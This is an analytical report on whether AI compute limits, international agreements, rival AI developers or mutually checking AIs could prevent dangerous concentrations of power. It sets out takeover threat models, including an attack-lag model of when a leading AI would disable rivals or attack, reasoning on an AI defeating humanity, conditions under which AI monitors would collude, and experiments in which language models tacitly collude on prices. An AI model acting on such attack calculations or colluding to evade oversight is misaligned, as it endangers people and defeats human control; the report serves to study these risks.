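Many proposals limit the number of arithmetic operations developers may use to train a model. This is convenient because regulators can estimate the number before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only once it exists. However, a fixed limit becomes weaker as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If so, training a model to the level that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two.

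The table shows how many chips a developer would need to train the same model in 100 days if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly the rate a leading chip from 2023 might reach.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 22 |

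At first the developer needs a very large data center, which is hard to hide, but after three years a single room is enough. To keep the same model out of reach, regulators would have to lower the threshold by about 14 percent every month and inspect smaller and smaller sites.

A limit of 10^26 training operations may already be too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had recommended since June that regulation of large developers start at 10^25. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, that tenfold cut would offset only about 15 months of progress.

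backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computers. One reply was that covert projects must be easier than the authors of Plan A assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, was less worried. He guessed that Anthropic's most capable models used more than 10^26 operations, and that recreating even the earlier Fable 5.0 with the latest methods would still take about that many. On his view, what matters is how much computing the truly dangerous abilities need, which nobody knows.

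Efficiency might also improve more slowly under an agreement, since researchers use large computers to test new algorithms. Governments could restrict research on algorithms directly, but ideas are much harder to track than shipments of chips. Plan A would instead make developers publish their advances. Developers could then no longer keep a dangerous breakthrough secret, but hidden projects would get every published improvement too.

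### Whether one hidden project would be enough

An agreement that stops 99 projects may fail if the hundredth produces an AI that can defeat everyone. Violations can be hard to detect. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a secret weapons program with about 40,000 workers. Western intelligence did not grasp the program's scale until defectors revealed it. A hidden AI project might need far fewer people, especially once AIs did most of the research.

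Supporters of Plan A reply that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. That is plausible, but a slower project could still be dangerous. If a hidden project had 1 percent of the world's AI computing power and access to every improvement in algorithms, and those improvements made AI computing six times as effective each year, then after about two years and seven months it could do what all the world's computers could do at the start. If the open projects had paused, it would have caught up with them. If they had continued cautiously, they would still be ahead and might be able to defend against it. This is a good reason for a long agreement to allow slow progress instead of imposing a complete freeze, although slow progress is also dangerous.

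Another reply, in a reader's *Executive summary* of the plan, is that companies already run many secret AI projects, so an agreement that left only one or two would be an improvement. This is a fair answer to anyone who would reject an imperfect deal, but it doesn't show that the improvement would be enough, especially if a single indifferent AI could ruin everyone.

Inspectors might also find signs of a hidden project without being able to prove it exists. If a data center used more power than it had declared, the cause could be a secret training run or an accounting error. Officials would have to choose between accusing a rival on weak evidence and waiting for better evidence while any secret project continued.

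### Whether sabotage would start a war

Deterrence requires states to make this kind of judgment under great pressure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that people often misjudge what it can do. Two states might therefore each expect to win a war. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. Such mistakes would make a preemptive attack more likely.

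Sabotage could add to these dangers. A cyberattack on a training run might look like preparation for an attack on military networks, particularly if the data center also served the army. A state that lost its best computers might conclude that it was about to fall behind permanently, and retaliate while it still could.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer mainly that states can prepare. If each side knows beforehand that a particular act will bring a particular cyberattack, it is less likely to mistake the attack for the start of a war. Plan A puts data centers in third countries, which would make destroying them even less provocative. But a state would have to accept this vulnerability before the crisis, when it might think its rival was using the negotiations to catch up.

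An uncontrolled race also risks war, so the danger of war is not a decisive argument against deterrence. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could make both war and loss of control less likely by not provoking a race.

### What the extra time would be for

None of these designs would make an AI care about people, so their value depends on how people use the extra time. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei believes that even an extra year or two, if researchers used it to advance alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help.

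They disagree about how quickly researchers can solve the problem. If researchers have a 50 percent chance of solving it each year, they have a 75 percent chance of solving it within two years. If the yearly chance is 10 percent, they have only a 19 percent chance within two years and a 65 percent chance within ten. Nobody knows the true rate, and it may depend on having advanced AIs to study, which is one argument for slowing down gradually. Researchers might also wrongly believe they had solved the problem, and the agreement would then end too early.

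A limit would remove the need to solve alignment only if it were permanent. An agreement with a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year would have an 82 percent chance of surviving for ten years, 36 percent for 50 and 13 percent for a century. Such agreements are therefore much better suited to providing a decade to work on alignment than to replacing a solution. An agreement that covered only AI development would also leave companies and states free to compete in using the AIs they already had, so it wouldn't stop the gradual erosion of human interests.

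### Whether one power would stay limited

An agreement that states can quit or defy may fail when it matters most, because a state close to superintelligence has the most to gain by leaving. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. But an authority that could enforce the agreement by stopping any project anywhere, even in the strongest state, would have one of the powers by which Bostrom defines a singleton, because it could prevent anyone from using AI to become strong enough to challenge it.

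An authority with power only over AI would leave states with their own laws, courts and armies. If the authority became corrupt, people in many countries could criticize it and governments could organize against it, which would be impossible under a bad singleton with complete surveillance. An authority that can only forbid things is also less dangerous than one that can give orders, since it can't easily force anyone to adopt its vision of a good society.

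But it may be hard to keep the power so narrow. In the table above, inspectors first need to watch a few enormous buildings, but after three or four years they have to look for a few dozen chips in an office or a basement. An agreement that depends on finding them would need more and more surveillance of ordinary life. AI will also probably do more of the world's work each year. An authority that could switch off computers in 2026 could stop a training run, but if hospitals, banks and armies came to depend on the same computers, it could stop a whole country from functioning. To keep the power narrow, designers would need to make chips that let inspectors block training without blocking everything else.

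Limited authorities can also grow. The European Coal and Steel Community began with two industries and developed into the European Union, which makes laws on many subjects. Its members agreed to each step, though, and the United Kingdom later left. An authority over AI couldn't safely let a major power leave, so its members would have less protection if it started to expand.

It could also go wrong without expanding. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, whose objections to Amodei's proposed law appear in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), argues that the regulator would be the law's single point of failure. He says that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it, and that established companies might write the rules to keep out competitors. An international authority would have the same weakness on a larger scale.

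Such an authority would be more dangerous if it ran advanced AI itself. If an international organization held most of the world's frontier computers, one bad leader, one theft or one misaligned AI could turn it into the threat it was meant to prevent. Members' off-switches would help only if they worked against the organization's own AI. National regulators who verify one another's work, as in Plan A, would avoid much of this danger because no single body would hold most of the computers. But they would find it harder to stop the United States or China from breaking the agreement. And if those two countries enforced it together, no other country could leave or resist their authority over AI.

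## Whether one AI would outrun the rest

A balance among AIs doesn't require treaties or inspectors, but it ends once one AI can overpower the others. Whether that happens depends on how far ahead the leader gets during an intelligence explosion and what it can do with that lead before its rivals are ready.

### Sharing ideas or hoarding them

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008. "Foom" is slang for a sudden burst of self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought one AI project might improve itself so quickly that the rest of the world couldn't keep up. Hanson thought growth would come, as it usually has, from many teams that trade with one another and copy one another's ideas.

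Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools especially good for improving one another. It keeps its improvements to itself and emerges only when its costs are so low that it could dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better and better tools for thinking. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a head start in self-improving tools could let a small team get far ahead of everyone else, this team should have had a good chance, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small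 ones usually come from a big community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought human brains were a better precedent, since they did take over the world. He thought the key factor was how quickly a competitor could use its output to improve further. A computer mouse makes a programmer slightly faster, but an AI that is better at AI research can immediately start work on a still better one. He added that some advantages are hard to share. Two companies can use the same design, but an AI that takes over poorly defended computers across the internet can keep other AIs off them.

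The two men agreed on much of what determines how far a winner gets ahead. Leads grow when success brings more resources, and when a few crucial choices matter more than many small ones. They shrink when information leaks, or when competitors use common standards and need one another's products. Hanson thought leaks had become more important over time. Our form of life seems to have eliminated all others on Earth, whereas the first farmers and the first industrial countries gained much smaller leads.

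Events since then partly support each of them. AI companies now use AI to build AI, so the loop Yudkowsky described is much tighter than anything in Engelbart's laboratory. But several companies run such loops at once, and Owen and Bye's test suggests the companies' AIs still depend on ideas from people.

Companies also try hard to stop leaks. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers."

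### Attack, defense and lag

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, whose ten percent thought experiment favored a world with many AIs, also built a model of whether such a world would last. It has two AIs, and events run as follows:

1. The first AI comes into existence and begins its takeoff. Takeoff ends when the AI is pursuing its goals on its own and is capable of planning an attack or a defense.
2. The second AI begins its takeoff later. The delay between the two is the lag.
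3. After its takeoff, the first AI needs time to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disable the second.
4. After its own takeoff, the second AI needs time to build a defense that would stop the attack.

If takeoff lasts T days for both AIs, the first AI's attack is ready after T + attack time, and the second AI's defense is ready after T + lag + defense time. The first AI therefore wins if the attack time is shorter than the lag plus the defense time. T delays both sides equally, so the winner is the same whether takeoff lasts a week or ten years, as long as the attack time, lag and defense time don't change.

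The condition favors the attacker. A defender that works exactly as fast as the attacker still loses, because it starts later.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work through two cases. With the day as the unit, they are:

| Case | Lag | Attack time | Defense time | Chance that the first AI wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, fast attack | 60 | 6 | 3 | Almost 100% |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 | 30 | 3 | About 0.3% |

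These durations are averages. The actual durations follow bell curves with standard deviations of one to three days. In the long-lag case, the attack is ready 57 days before the defense, with a combined uncertainty of only about three days. In the short-lag case, the attack comes 12 days too late on average, with an uncertainty of about four days, so the first AI would need a great deal of luck to attack in time.

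That second result depends on knowing the attack time to within a few days, which nobody does. If the standard deviation of the attack time were 15 days instead of three, the first AI's chance would rise from 0.3 percent to 22 percent. A longer lag would also help the first AI. With a lag of 27 days and everything else as in the table, the two sides would have even chances.

Someone who can't estimate the durations can still compare them. The first AI wins whenever its attack takes less time than the lag alone, or less time than the defense alone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of a person who expects lags of months, but attacks and defenses of only days. That person's probabilities imply at least a 92 percent chance that the first AI wins.

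Research on hacking provisionally supports the view that attacks would be faster than defenses. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, so it has the advantage when both sides make little effort. With enough effort on both sides, the advantage can shift to the defender. If a system has 100 flaws and each side has a 50 percent chance of finding any given one, the attacker will almost certainly find a flaw that the defender has missed. If each side's chance is 99.9 percent, the attacker has about a 90 percent chance of finding no flaw that the defender has missed. Very capable AIs might therefore be safer from one another than moderately capable ones, provided they had time to finish the search.

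### When the leader would hold back

In the model so far, the first AI attacks automatically. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein extend the model to a more realistic AI, which compares what it could gain by attacking with what it could lose. A failed attack might bring retaliation or end the AI's trade with others.

For example, suppose an AI values victory at 100 points, peaceful coexistence at 20 and a failed attack at zero. It should attack if its chance of success is above 20 percent. If punishment lowers the value of a failed attack to −80, it should attack only if its chance is above 56 percent. If failure leaves it no worse off than never having attacked, it should attack however small its chance.

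Penalties can't do much when the lag is long, because an AI that is almost sure to win has little reason to worry about losing. They work best when the lag is already short enough to leave the outcome in doubt.

An AI might also not know whether it is ahead. If it is behind, its attack will probably come too late, and a rival may already be preparing to attack it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this uncertainty would make AIs more likely to defend. That seems right when lags are short, but defense is nearly useless to an AI that is far behind. In the long-lag case, the leader could attack on day 6, while the other AI's defense wouldn't be ready until day 63. An AI that expects its rival to attack might as well act as if it is ahead and attack too, because if it is behind, it is doomed either way. Uncertainty about who is ahead would give it a reason not to attack only if it thought the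 rival might hold back.

Having more rivals also makes it harder for the leader to rule alone, because it must defeat all of them. If it has an independent 90 percent chance against each, its chance of beating them all is 59 percent with five rivals and 12 percent with 20. It must also divide its resources among its attacks, while every AI has more possible attackers to defend against. But rivals that run the same software have the same flaws. Those furthest behind are also the easiest to defeat, so 20 rivals that are far behind might be less of an obstacle than one that is only a week behind.

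Encouraging more developers would also shorten the lag, because more of them would be close to the front. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't clearly recommend it, because it would also make it harder for humanity to decide not to build such AIs at all, or to find and disable the dangerous ones. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more confident about ensuring that attackers lose a lot if they fail, and about building tools that automatically find and fix security flaws, which people could also use to defend themselves.

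### How much the assumptions matter

Takeoff time can be ignored only if it is the same for both AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that an aligned AI might be slightly less capable than an unaligned one because its developers had to meet extra requirements. In the short-lag case, if the first AI's takeoff lasts 100 days and the second AI is aligned and takes 10 percent longer, the ten extra days would raise the first AI's chance of winning from 0.3 percent to 32 percent. With a takeoff of several years, the same 10 percent would decide which AI wins. But a follower that can copy the leader's methods might take off faster than the leader did.

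The model also treats a defense as either complete or absent, however strong the attacker is. Bostrom thinks relative strength matters, and that a takeoff that speeds up would widen the gap between projects. In his example, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to a crossover point, after which it mostly improves itself, and three more months to become a strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead finishes in month 12. Its rival reaches the crossover point, where its fastest growth begins, in month 15, three months after the leader has finished.

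Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the shape of takeoff makes no difference in their model, because it doesn't change the lag, the attack time or the defense time. They accept that it would matter if the outcome depended on how capable each side was. Bostrom assumes that it does, which seems more realistic, because a defense that could stop an equal might fail against an AI many times more capable. A lag of six months is therefore probably more dangerous when progress is fast.

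A different assumption, that the defense begins only after the second AI has taken off, makes the model too pessimistic. People can already use today's AIs to fix software, isolate important computers and keep backups. In the long-lag case, a defense that began 57 days earlier would be ready at about the same time as the attack. But weaker AIs would have to prepare for attacks that only a stronger AI could invent.

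The model doesn't allow for bargaining either. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that a leader would keep a promise to spare a weaker rival if it could still gain by attacking, though they grant that valuable trade might change this.

### Which kind of explosion concentrates power

Even a leader that improves quickly may need things from other people. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish explosions by how much AIs would have to take over of the work of making AI. The percentages in the table are their rough estimates of the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation, if regulation and conflict didn't interfere.

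| Type | What AI must automate | Longest delay | Chance of acceleration | Who would have power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a new model | 50% | Probably American companies, perhaps only one |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | Many months to make new chips | 75% | Also the countries that supply chip technology, such as Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands |
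| Full-stack | All of this, plus mining, construction and running chip factories | Years to build factories | 90% | Many countries, including China and the Gulf states |

A software explosion would concentrate power most. The country or company with the best algorithms and the most chips could continue without anyone else's help, and might get far enough ahead to hold nearly all the power. A company that needs better chips depends on chipmakers in Taiwan and machine makers in the Netherlands, which could slow it down or demand a share. A full-stack explosion would involve so many suppliers that no single company could easily control it.

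The type of intelligence explosion driven by software research is therefore the most threatening to a balance of power, but also the least certain to accelerate. It would probably still come first, because AIs can do software research without robots or factories, and AI companies have plenty of data about how their own staff do it.

Davidson and colleagues think a software explosion might also stop early. In their "bumpy" scenario, better software makes existing chips about a thousand times more effective, roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and then progress slows until industry produces better chips. Rivals might catch up during the slowdown, but only if the leader didn't use its temporary advantage against them. If software could improve until it neared physical limits, which they put very roughly at four such jumps, the leader would have much more time to pull away.

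Chan and colleagues project that the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if the returns to research stayed at their central estimates and nothing else slowed progress. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. If two developers were three months apart at that point, the leader would be ahead by two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

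Limited computing power may make a software explosion impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues find the evidence on this mixed. If chips are the main limit, the number each company owns will matter more than a few months' lead in algorithms, so a rival with more chips could overtake the leader.

### How far apart developers are

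The leading companies' models have recently been close in capability. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark, all released between February and April 2026, scored between 155 and 159, with overlapping margins of error. For comparison, about eight points separated GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months later.

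Developers of open-weight models trail these companies. Their lag matters because these models are what most people, companies and governments could run themselves if the leading developers refused to serve them. Raschka (2026) measured the lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

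Other tests show longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looked only at skills relevant to hacking. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a larger gap on those with private questions.

| Test | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, December 3, 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
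| Epoch Capabilities Index, average from January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| Epoch's index of cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models* |

The difference between scores on public and private benchmarks suggests that some developers train their models on public test questions, or on very similar ones. Private benchmarks are probably a better guide to how models would perform on new problems, although some of their operators use outside companies to host open-weight models, which may lower those models' scores a little.

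In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's terms, a leader 93 days ahead of open-weight models could defeat anyone relying on them if it could attack in less than about three months. A lead of six or seven months in hacking would give it about twice as long. The leading companies may be only weeks apart, so a balance of power among them is more plausible than one that includes everyone else.

### Models the public can't see

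These figures compare only released models. The true lead may be larger, because companies develop and use models before releasing them. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR examined three internal Anthropic models that were better than any public model. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes results OpenAI reported for an internal model that predicts text better than GPT-6.2.

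If the leading company keeps its best model private for three months and a follower releases its own immediately, the follower will be six months behind when it appears to be three. During an intelligence explosion, companies would have even more reason to keep their best models private, since they could use them to build better ones.

Including internal models also changes estimates of the rate of progress. METR estimates that Anthropic's rate of progress had nearly doubled, though Rodriguez notes that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 times rose to 1.9 when it included the recent internal models. He thinks that someone who saw only public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate.

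If one company progressed at twice the old pace while a rival stayed at the old pace, the faster company would gain a year of old-pace progress on its rival every year. Nothing suggests this has happened among the leading companies so far. OpenAI also uses AI agents throughout its research, and their success rate on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October.

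Trailing companies also have unreleased models, so the gap between released models could exaggerate the real one. Outsiders can't be sure which leading company is ahead, or by how much. This uncertainty could make a surprise attack by one company's AI riskier for the AI that launched it, but it also means governments might learn of a dangerous lead only after someone had used it.

### How a lag becomes a gap in ability

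A six-month lag is a larger gap in capability when AI improves quickly. METR measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. The best public models have reached a time horizon of 27 hours.

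At that rate, the length of tasks AI can do doubles 1.67 times in six months, which multiplies it by about 3.2. So when the leader can do tasks that would take a person 27 hours, a developer six months behind can do tasks that would take about eight and a half. The next table shows how many times longer the leader's tasks would be for other lags and rates of progress.

| Lag | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every month |
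|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.8 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 3.2 | 64 |
| 9 months | 1.7 | 5.7 | 512 |

The last column is hypothetical, but it shows how a lag that hardly matters in ordinary times could matter enormously in an explosion. Even a stable lag doesn't guarantee a stable balance, because two developers could stay six months apart throughout while the difference in what their AIs could do kept growing.

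The figure of 3.2 is fairly robust as a description of METR's tests. ErnestScribbler reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of about two, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. A 10 percent change would put the ratio for a six-month lag between 2.9 and 3.6.

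It is less clear how well the tests predict performance on real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than forecasts based on METR's chart, and that the difference is growing. Tests favor tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real research is messier. By OpenAI's own figures, its agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

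METR found a similar weakness in judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. If choosing what to research stays difficult for AIs, a leader will still need talented people and outside ideas, as Hanson expected. That would slow an explosion and give followers more time. But AIs' judgment is improving too, and a leader whose AIs developed good judgment first could suddenly be much further ahead than the trend suggests.

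### Whether a lead would be decisive

No company could take over the world with an AI that completes 27-hour tasks half the time, even if every rival were six months behind. But a similar lead could be enough later, when AIs are far more capable and improving much faster. Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as an example of where a modest lead could become decisive. Software attacks can spread within hours, so an attack might take far less time than any realistic lead would last. An AI that captured its rivals' computers could also use them to improve itself further, as Yudkowsky suggested in 2008.

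A lead in AI might not translate so easily into power. Thinking faster doesn't make cell cultures grow faster or let anyone build a factory overnight. Chan and colleagues point out that even generally superhuman AIs might not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments and new supply chains take time. AIs might also surpass people in hacking and mathematics long before they did so in everything else, which would give others a warning. Rivals could copy the leader's methods. Where defense is easier than attack, more capable AI might also make the world more stable.

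A leader might also choose not to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't try to rule the world. This is only moderately reassuring, because the United States had few bombs at first, and its leaders and citizens had strong reasons not to start another war. An indifferent AI would care about its own losses, but not about the people who would die.

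Defeating other AIs is also different from defeating humanity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein designed their model for AIs that can disable one another by hacking. They think a conflict between an AI and humanity would be more like a conventional war, which their model doesn't describe well. An AI that disabled every rival in a week would still face armies, and it would need people to run power stations until it had robots to replace them. Defeating humanity could therefore take it years, and it might fail.

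But an AI could end a balance of power without a decisive strategic advantage. People who rely on rival AIs to protect them would lose that protection as soon as the leading AI disabled those rivals or took over their data centers, even if it couldn't yet rule the world. They would then have to resist the most capable AI with whatever weaker systems remained. So the arguments about factories and experiments are stronger evidence that a takeover would be slow than that a balance would survive.

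The balance looks most fragile if software alone can drive a long explosion and the leader can keep its discoveries secret. It looks much stronger if progress soon depends on new chips, because many countries would then have something the leader needed. As of late 2026, the leading companies seem close enough that a balance could exist when an explosion begins, but this is only weak evidence about how long the balance would last.

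Slowing the explosion would help rivals keep up. If Amodei's proposed law made the leader wait 90 days between generations of AI, a rival three months behind could almost catch up, provided the law let the rival keep working. Catching up would do less to preserve the balance if the leader's AI could already attack, so the waits would have to start before then.

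## Whether AIs would check one another or combine

Even if AIs stay close in ability, the balance between them protects people only if they act as rivals. The arguments about merging and about agreements written in code are theoretical and concern very capable AIs. Researchers have also begun to test how existing AIs behave when they interact in markets and on shared projects.

K. Eric Drexler makes the most detailed case that AIs could check one another. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that people could get reliable answers from superintelligent systems they don't trust if they divide the work among many systems and make it hard for those systems to conspire.

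### Drexler's conditions

Drexler would organize a large project as follows:

1. Several AIs compete to propose plans and to criticize one another's proposals.
2. People choose a plan, with advice from AIs that compete to find problems.
3. Specialized AIs carry out the plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule.
4. Other AIs monitor the work and report to people.

AIs that proposed a harmful plan could get it past people only if every critic, adviser and monitor able to recognize it stayed silent. Drexler lists six conditions that affect how hard this would be to achieve. The last column of the table compares these conditions with how people use AI now.

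| Makes collusion harder | Makes collusion easier | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A plot needs many AIs | It needs only a few | Companies run enormous numbers of agents, but on models from a few developers |
| One defector can ruin it | Partial participation is enough | Depends on the task |
| The AIs have different histories and opposing aims | They have similar ones | Many agents are copies, and rival models have much in common |
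| They can exchange little information | They can communicate freely | Agents often share files, message boards and the internet |
| Each makes one decision, which the others can hardly observe | They meet repeatedly and see what the others do | Agents work for longer and longer, often in view of one another |
| They know little about their situation | They all know it, and know that the others do | Models learn from much of the same public text, including discussions of AI |

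Few of the conditions that hinder collusion hold today unless a designer deliberately creates them. This is a reason to doubt that ordinary competition among AI companies will hinder collusion. It doesn't refute Drexler, who claims that designers can create these conditions.

Adding AIs can help or hurt, depending on how many a plot needs. Suppose a plot fails unless every AI keeps quiet, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of doing so. With 20 AIs, the plot stays secret 36 percent of the time, and with 100 AIs, less than 1 percent. Now suppose instead that any five willing AIs could carry out the plot, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of being willing. With 20 AIs, the chance that at least five are willing is 0.3 percent, but with 100 it is 56 percent. So it makes sense to have many AIs check a design that any one of them can block, but not to give many AIs access to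 a dangerous tool.

It is also harder than it sounds to give AIs opposing aims. If one AI wanted as many paperclips as possible and another wanted as few as possible, every gain for one would be a loss for the other, and they would have nothing to trade. Most rivals' aims aren't directly opposed. An AI that wants paperclips and one that wants staples can both gain by taking people's resources and dividing them. Designers could give a critic a score that rises exactly as the proposer's score falls, but that would make them opponents only within the task. If they cared about anything beyond their scores, they could still make a deal.

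Some of the conditions make AIs less useful. Drexler wants AIs that answer each question without remembering earlier ones. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports an experiment in which GPT-4 set prices for a monopoly. It settled on the best price in all 12 runs when it could keep notes, but in only six when the researchers erased the notes after every round. Some form of memory has since become standard in AI agents. A company that used only AIs without memory might lose customers to one that didn't, but it could still use them for safety checks.

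Even some people who find Drexler convincing think that two superintelligent AIs set to argue against each other would probably collude, and that only large, carefully designed groups would be safe. It is mostly unknown how much the number of agents, their similarity and their means of communication affect collusion. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on interactions among AIs, is still looking for work on these questions.

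### Raising prices without an agreement

Researchers have studied collusion mostly through prices, which are easy to measure. In the main experiment by Fish and colleagues, two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each was told to maximize its own firm's long-run profit, and could see past prices and its own sales. The instructions didn't mention cooperation or reveal that the competitor was an AI, and the copies couldn't exchange messages. Both firms still charged more than they would have under competition. With one version of the instructions, they earned almost as much as a monopoly would. With another, which mentioned that a lower price usually brings more sales, their prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

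The researchers reset the runs to an earlier round and replaced an AI's written plans with a warning about price wars. The AI then set higher prices, so fear of a price war was probably one reason prices were high. In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. The firms charged 1.79 on average, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. They gained a little under half of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made.

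Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, used a similar market with four firms, and the payoffs show why repeated meetings make collusion easier. If every firm charges the monopoly price, each earns 0.20 per round. If one firm cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and the others earn only 0.08 each, so cutting the price is better in a single round. But if the others respond by dropping to the competitive price, at which everyone earns 0.08, the firm that cheated gains 0.14 once and loses 0.12 in every later round. After two of those later rounds, it is worse off than if it had never cheated.

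Limiting communication may do little to stop agents from coordinating prices in such markets. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which three to eight agents with identical costs sold goods. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

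All these agents ran on models from a single developer. To find out whether models from rival developers behave differently, Lee used the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. On Lee's index, 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. All four firms used the same model in the table cells where the row and column match. In the other cells, two firms used each model.

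| | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini** | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| **Claude** | | 0.79 | 0.33 | −0.04 |
| **DeepSeek** | | | 0.24 | −0.11 |
| **GPT** | | | | −0.15 |

Mixing models from different developers didn't reliably reduce collusion. Gemini and Claude colluded more with each other than with copies of themselves. But when each firm used a different model, the collusion index was 0.02, compared with an average of 0.40 in markets where every firm used the same model.

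That last result may have more to do with GPT than with diversity. GPT's prices kept drifting, which stopped the other models from settling on a price. Prices settled in only 11 of 100 runs that included GPT, compared with 102 of 120 runs without it. GPT wasn't especially competitive. When all four firms used it, they usually charged more than a monopoly would and lost customers. Without GPT, the markets with two models averaged 0.66 and the markets with one model averaged 0.58.

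Lee tested only one set of instructions and one kind of market, and most of the differences between mixed and single-model markets could be due to chance once we correct for the number of comparisons. But Lee reports a similar finding from *Institutional AI* (2026), in which pairs of firms chose how much to produce. Models from different developers colluded about as much as copies of the same model. Telling the models not to collude made little difference, but an outside enforcement system reduced collusion.

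These experiments are better evidence about how AIs behave in markets than about whether they would conspire against humanity. High prices benefited the firms that the AIs worked for, at the expense of customers, so no AI betrayed its own employer. The AIs also didn't enforce their cooperation strictly. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new price cut by a rival only 22 percent of the time, and DeepSeek made more money by charging slightly less. This looks more like compatible habits than a deal, but such habits could still defeat a plan that relies on AIs to compete.

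### A shared taste for AI writing

AI inspectors would also have to judge what other AIs and people tell them. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked language models to choose between two products, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models usually chose the product with the AI's description.

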